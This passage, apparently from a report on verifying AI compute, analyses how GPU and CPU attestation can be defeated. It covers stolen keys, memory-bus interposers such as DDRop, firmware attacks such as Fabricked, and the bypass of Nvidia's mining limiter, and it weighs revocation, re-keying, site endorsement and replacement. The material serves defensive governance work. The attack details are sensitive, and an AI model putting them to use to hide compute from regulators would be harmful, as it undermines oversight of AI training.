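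With that key, they could sign a report for any software on any computer. They also presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, without extracting Nvidia's device key. They then ran GPU work with no protection while passing both checks.

For the fleet, counting GPUs still works because each GPU signs with its own key, but approving software does not. If the verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, a company can use one stolen key to sign for all 12,500 of the fleet's eight-GPU servers. If the verifier accepts only listed processors and matches each one to its GPUs, a company needs the keys of 125 servers to hide a training run on 1,000 GPUs. Stealing those keys takes more work, but the $1,000 device is reusable.

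*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the GPU's report inside the processor's, so that Intel's signature covers both. This stops someone without an Intel key from mixing reports, but a thief with an Intel key can sign a report containing any GPU's attestation. Having the GPU sign the processor's identity wouldn't solve the problem either, because the GPU signs whatever nonce it receives and can't detect which computer it is plugged into.

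Other attacks make the processor itself give a false report, so there is no stolen key to revoke. Battering RAM, from 2025, worked on an older type of memory and could leave no trace, according to KU Leuven (2025), where some of its discoverers work. Its successor, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), works on current servers. It uses a small board that somebody can install in minutes, with parts listed at $159, excluding research and labour. The board silently discards data on its way to memory, so the processor goes on reading old data. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this because it hides the contents of memory without proving that they are current.

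On Intel machines, the researchers used this to overwrite the record of what a virtual machine had loaded. A machine running any software could then pass as an approved one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attack is the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date Intel system of this kind, whereas earlier attacks only read data. Intel's stronger memory mode protects one customer's virtual machine from another's, but it doesn't stop attackers from falsifying the record of their own machine, which a company hiding a training run would want to do.

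The manufacturers don't plan to fix these attacks on current chips. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says physical attacks are outside its product's scope, and Intel (2025) took the same position. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the encryption circuit. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat these products are supposed to resist. A customer who trusts a cloud provider's guards may reasonably side with the manufacturers, but a regulator can't, because the guards work for the company it is checking.

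Some attacks don't need physical access. In 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack in which the server's operator interferes with how an AMD processor sets up its memory protection. The processor reports success while the protection is off, and the operator can forge attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time and that AMD issued firmware updates. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a September attack that also used the processor's internal network and allowed forged reports. StackWarp, disclosed in January, let an operator run code inside a protected virtual machine. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), AMD had already released updates for it.

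Software updates make these flaws less serious than the Milan one, provided the verifier refuses older versions. But a regulator that relied on AMD's reports would have had to raise its minimum version repeatedly, and could not have known how long anyone had been exploiting each flaw before it was disclosed.

### A gate that opens

Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining is the best-known example of a failed restriction on a GPU. In February 2021, Nvidia released a graphics card that ran at about half speed when it detected Ethereum mining. The company said the driver, chip and firmware checked one another so that nobody could remove the limit.

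The following month, Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that lifted the limit. It withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. Later that year, mining programs brought other limited cards up to about 70% of their full mining speed, and by May 2022 the cards could reach full speed. After its theft, Lapsus$ had also demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter. Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, which made the dispute irrelevant.

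Nobody had to forge Nvidia's signature to bypass the mining limiter. The driver released by mistake was genuine, and the mining programs avoided the pattern that the limiter detected. A gate on AI training would have the same weakness if it relied on recognising forbidden work. Disguising the work would not get it past a gate that blocks everything without a licence, but a mistaken release could still open that gate.

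### False reassurance and sudden stops

When a reporting root fails, the regulator may believe the false reports and reduce its other checks. Suppose the company finds a class-wide flaw that lets it copy device keys cheaply, and ships 1,000 chips a month to a forbidden buyer. The regulator still receives 100,000 valid replies every month. After two years, the buyer has received 24,000 chips. A regulator with no reporting system might have noticed sooner, because it would have kept sending inspectors.

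If someone disables the off-switch on every chip, the immediate gain goes to whoever holds the 500 smuggled chips, because the other 99,500 were already licensed. But the authority can no longer shut down any of the 100,000 chips, and it may not find out until it tries.

The opposite failure is immediately obvious. If the chips obey a stop command, an outsider who steals the command key can halt the whole fleet. The fleet cost $2.5 billion and might last five years, so each idle day wastes about $1.4 million of its purchase price. Forzani's stop circuit checks commands with a secret stored on the chip. If a manufacturer put the same secret in every chip, an attacker who extracted it from one could stop them all.

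Licences are safer in this respect because a thief could use a stolen licence key to permit work but not to forbid it. To stop licensed chips, an outsider would have to keep new licences from reaching them, for instance by attacking the authority's servers. The company would then have until its current licences ran out to respond.

### Detecting a compromise

The first step is to look for evidence that doesn't come from the suspect root. An inspector can challenge a randomly chosen chip through a cable plugged directly into it, so that a laptop across the building can't answer in its place. In the example above, 1,000 chips are missing after the first month, so a check of 300 positions would have a 95% chance of including at least one where the chip is missing. If an inspector's day costs $2,000 and covers 50 chips, the check costs $12,000 a month. The inspector has to see the chip as well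 as its reply, since the company could have moved a genuine chip from one rack to the next.

Electricity meters, delay measurements and physical fingerprints can also help, though each has limits. The fingerprint and location tests by Alpay and Alpay don't use a manufacturer's key, so they would still work if someone stole Nvidia's keys, but a dishonest owner might be able to fake the results.

A failed attestation is weaker evidence of cheating than it may seem. Nvidia warns that some of its Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, can fail after a legitimate memory repair. The repair permanently switches off a faulty part of the memory, which changes the measurements, and older drivers don't recognise the new values. If 1% of the fleet had such a repair, 1,000 chips that nobody had tampered with would fail. The regulator should ask for a driver update and a second test before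 accusing anybody.

### Revoking certificates, and whom it hurts

Once the regulator has confirmed a theft, it should revoke only what it must to contain the damage. Revoking one device certificate causes almost no disruption. If a chip's key has leaked but the chip has not been tampered with, the owner loses its attestation until an inspector can examine the chip, and should get a replacement or a new key.

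A flaw shared by every chip of one design forces a harder choice. Suppose ten companies each own 100,000 of these chips, and one company has copied the keys from 1,000 of its own. If the regulator can't tell which 1,000, revoking the design's certificate also disqualifies the 999,000 chips whose keys weren't copied. If the regulator revokes nothing, it keeps accepting reports it knows could be forged.

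The effect of revocation on honest owners depends on what the attestation controls. If it only informs a regulator, the owners face more inspections. If a chip needs a valid attestation to renew its licence, revocation would stop a million chips, nearly all of them lawful. It would have little effect on the smugglers, whose chips may no longer need a licence. The authority could separate revocation from licence renewal and keep renewing licences for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, while inspectors visit the sites.

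Automatic revocation would also invite sabotage. A competitor could buy a few second-hand chips, extract their keys and publish them to make the whole design look unsafe. Before revoking any keys beyond those published, the regulator should therefore ask how much the extraction cost and whether the method works on other chips.

### Replacing keys

New keys help only if the secret they are derived from is still safe and any flaw that exposed the old keys has been fixed. On an AMD processor, new firmware brings a new signing secret derived from the chip's root seed, so an attacker who has the seed can calculate the new secret too.

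Issuing new certificates over the network isn't safe after device keys have leaked, because anyone with a copied key can request a certificate just as convincingly as the chip can. Inspectors have to visit the chips in person. At five minutes a chip, the whole fleet would take 8,333 hours, or about 52 working days for 20 inspectors. At $100 an hour, that is $833,000, or roughly $8 a chip. The visit is worthwhile only if the chip can generate a new device key and the manufacturer has fixed the flaw that exposed the old one.

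If a licence key is divided by threshold signing and thieves take too few shares to sign, the holders can replace their shares without changing the chips. If thieves have the complete key, the chips must stop accepting it. A chip with several built-in keys can retire one by writing a fuse, but the owner has to let the instruction reach it. The company will probably cooperate to keep its lawful chips running, but whoever holds the 500 smuggled chips will not, so those chips will keep accepting the stolen key.

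### Trusting only inspected sites

If the manufacturers won't repair their processors, the verifier can stop trusting machines that an attacker could open. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking where a processor is, or accepting only listed processors in places known to be secure. Attestation alone doesn't do this. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker diverted a connection from the machine a customer had checked to a different one. Sardar tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

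Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it guards. It works in four steps:

1. The organisation reads the unique identity that the manufacturer gave each processor and confirms it against the manufacturer's certificates.
2. It signs its own certificate for that identity.
3. A verifier checks the processor's attestation in the usual way, then checks the organisation's certificate.
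4. The verifier accepts the machine only if both contain the same identity.

If an attacker steals a key from a processor at home, the manufacturer's certificate still ties the key to that processor, which the organisation never endorsed. The organisation can also withdraw an endorsement immediately, without waiting for Intel or AMD. In tests the extra check took about five milliseconds, so checking all 12,500 servers one after another would add about a minute. The software handles four designs from Intel, AMD and Arm, though Sakurai tested the Arm design in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

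Sakurai compares the scheme with several others:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Covers only AMD, and other organisations probably can't use it |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only Intel |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud provider, through a TPM | The TPM adds delay and another target for attack |
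| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations, through a shared register | Registering each machine is expensive |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The verifier has to trust that organisation's guards |

Speed matters less to a regulator than this comparison suggests. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk et al., 2025) introduces Data Center Execution Assurance, and the slower of the scheme's two TPM checks takes about 550 milliseconds. Even if run one after another, 12,500 such checks would take less than two hours. The choice of who does the vouching matters much more. In the regulated fleet, the company can't vouch for itself, so the endorsement would have to come from the regulator or from an independent operator that controls the building. For a treaty, the Alliance's shared register looks more suitable despite its cost, because its members don't have to trust one another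 and a majority must approve each addition.

An endorsement also shows only that the organisation had the machine when it signed, so the organisation needs seals and regular stock-takes to know that the machine is still there. A thief may have copied the key before the machine arrived, and Sakurai suggests resetting such secrets at installation where the processor allows it. Endorsement doesn't stop the building's own administrators from using Fabricked or the Milan attack, because both work through software. An independent operator would therefore have to control the servers' firmware as well as physical access to the building.

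### Replacing the chips

The last resort is to replace the hardware. Replacing all 100,000 GPUs would cost $2.5 billion at the original price. If the fleet were halfway through a five-year life, scrapping it would write off $1.25 billion of remaining value. Replacement would take 20 months if the manufacturer could supply 5,000 GPUs a month. A flaw confined to the main processors would be cheaper to remove. With two processors in each server at, say, $10,000 each, replacing them across the fleet would cost $250 million, assuming that a safe model fitted the same servers.

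For a reporting mechanism, replacing the chips is seldom worth the money while inspectors still have access to them. For a fleet spread over 50 sites, 600 visits a year at $5,000 each would cost $3 million. The regulator could therefore rely on inspections until the chips reach the end of their normal lives, then require a sound root in their successors. The purchase contract should specify who pays for the visits, since the manufacturer may be at fault.

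There is no such substitute for an off-switch. The company can return its lawful chips for replacement, but nobody can recall the 500 that smugglers hold. If the flaw has disabled their off-switches, those chips will keep working until they break down or become too old to be worth running.
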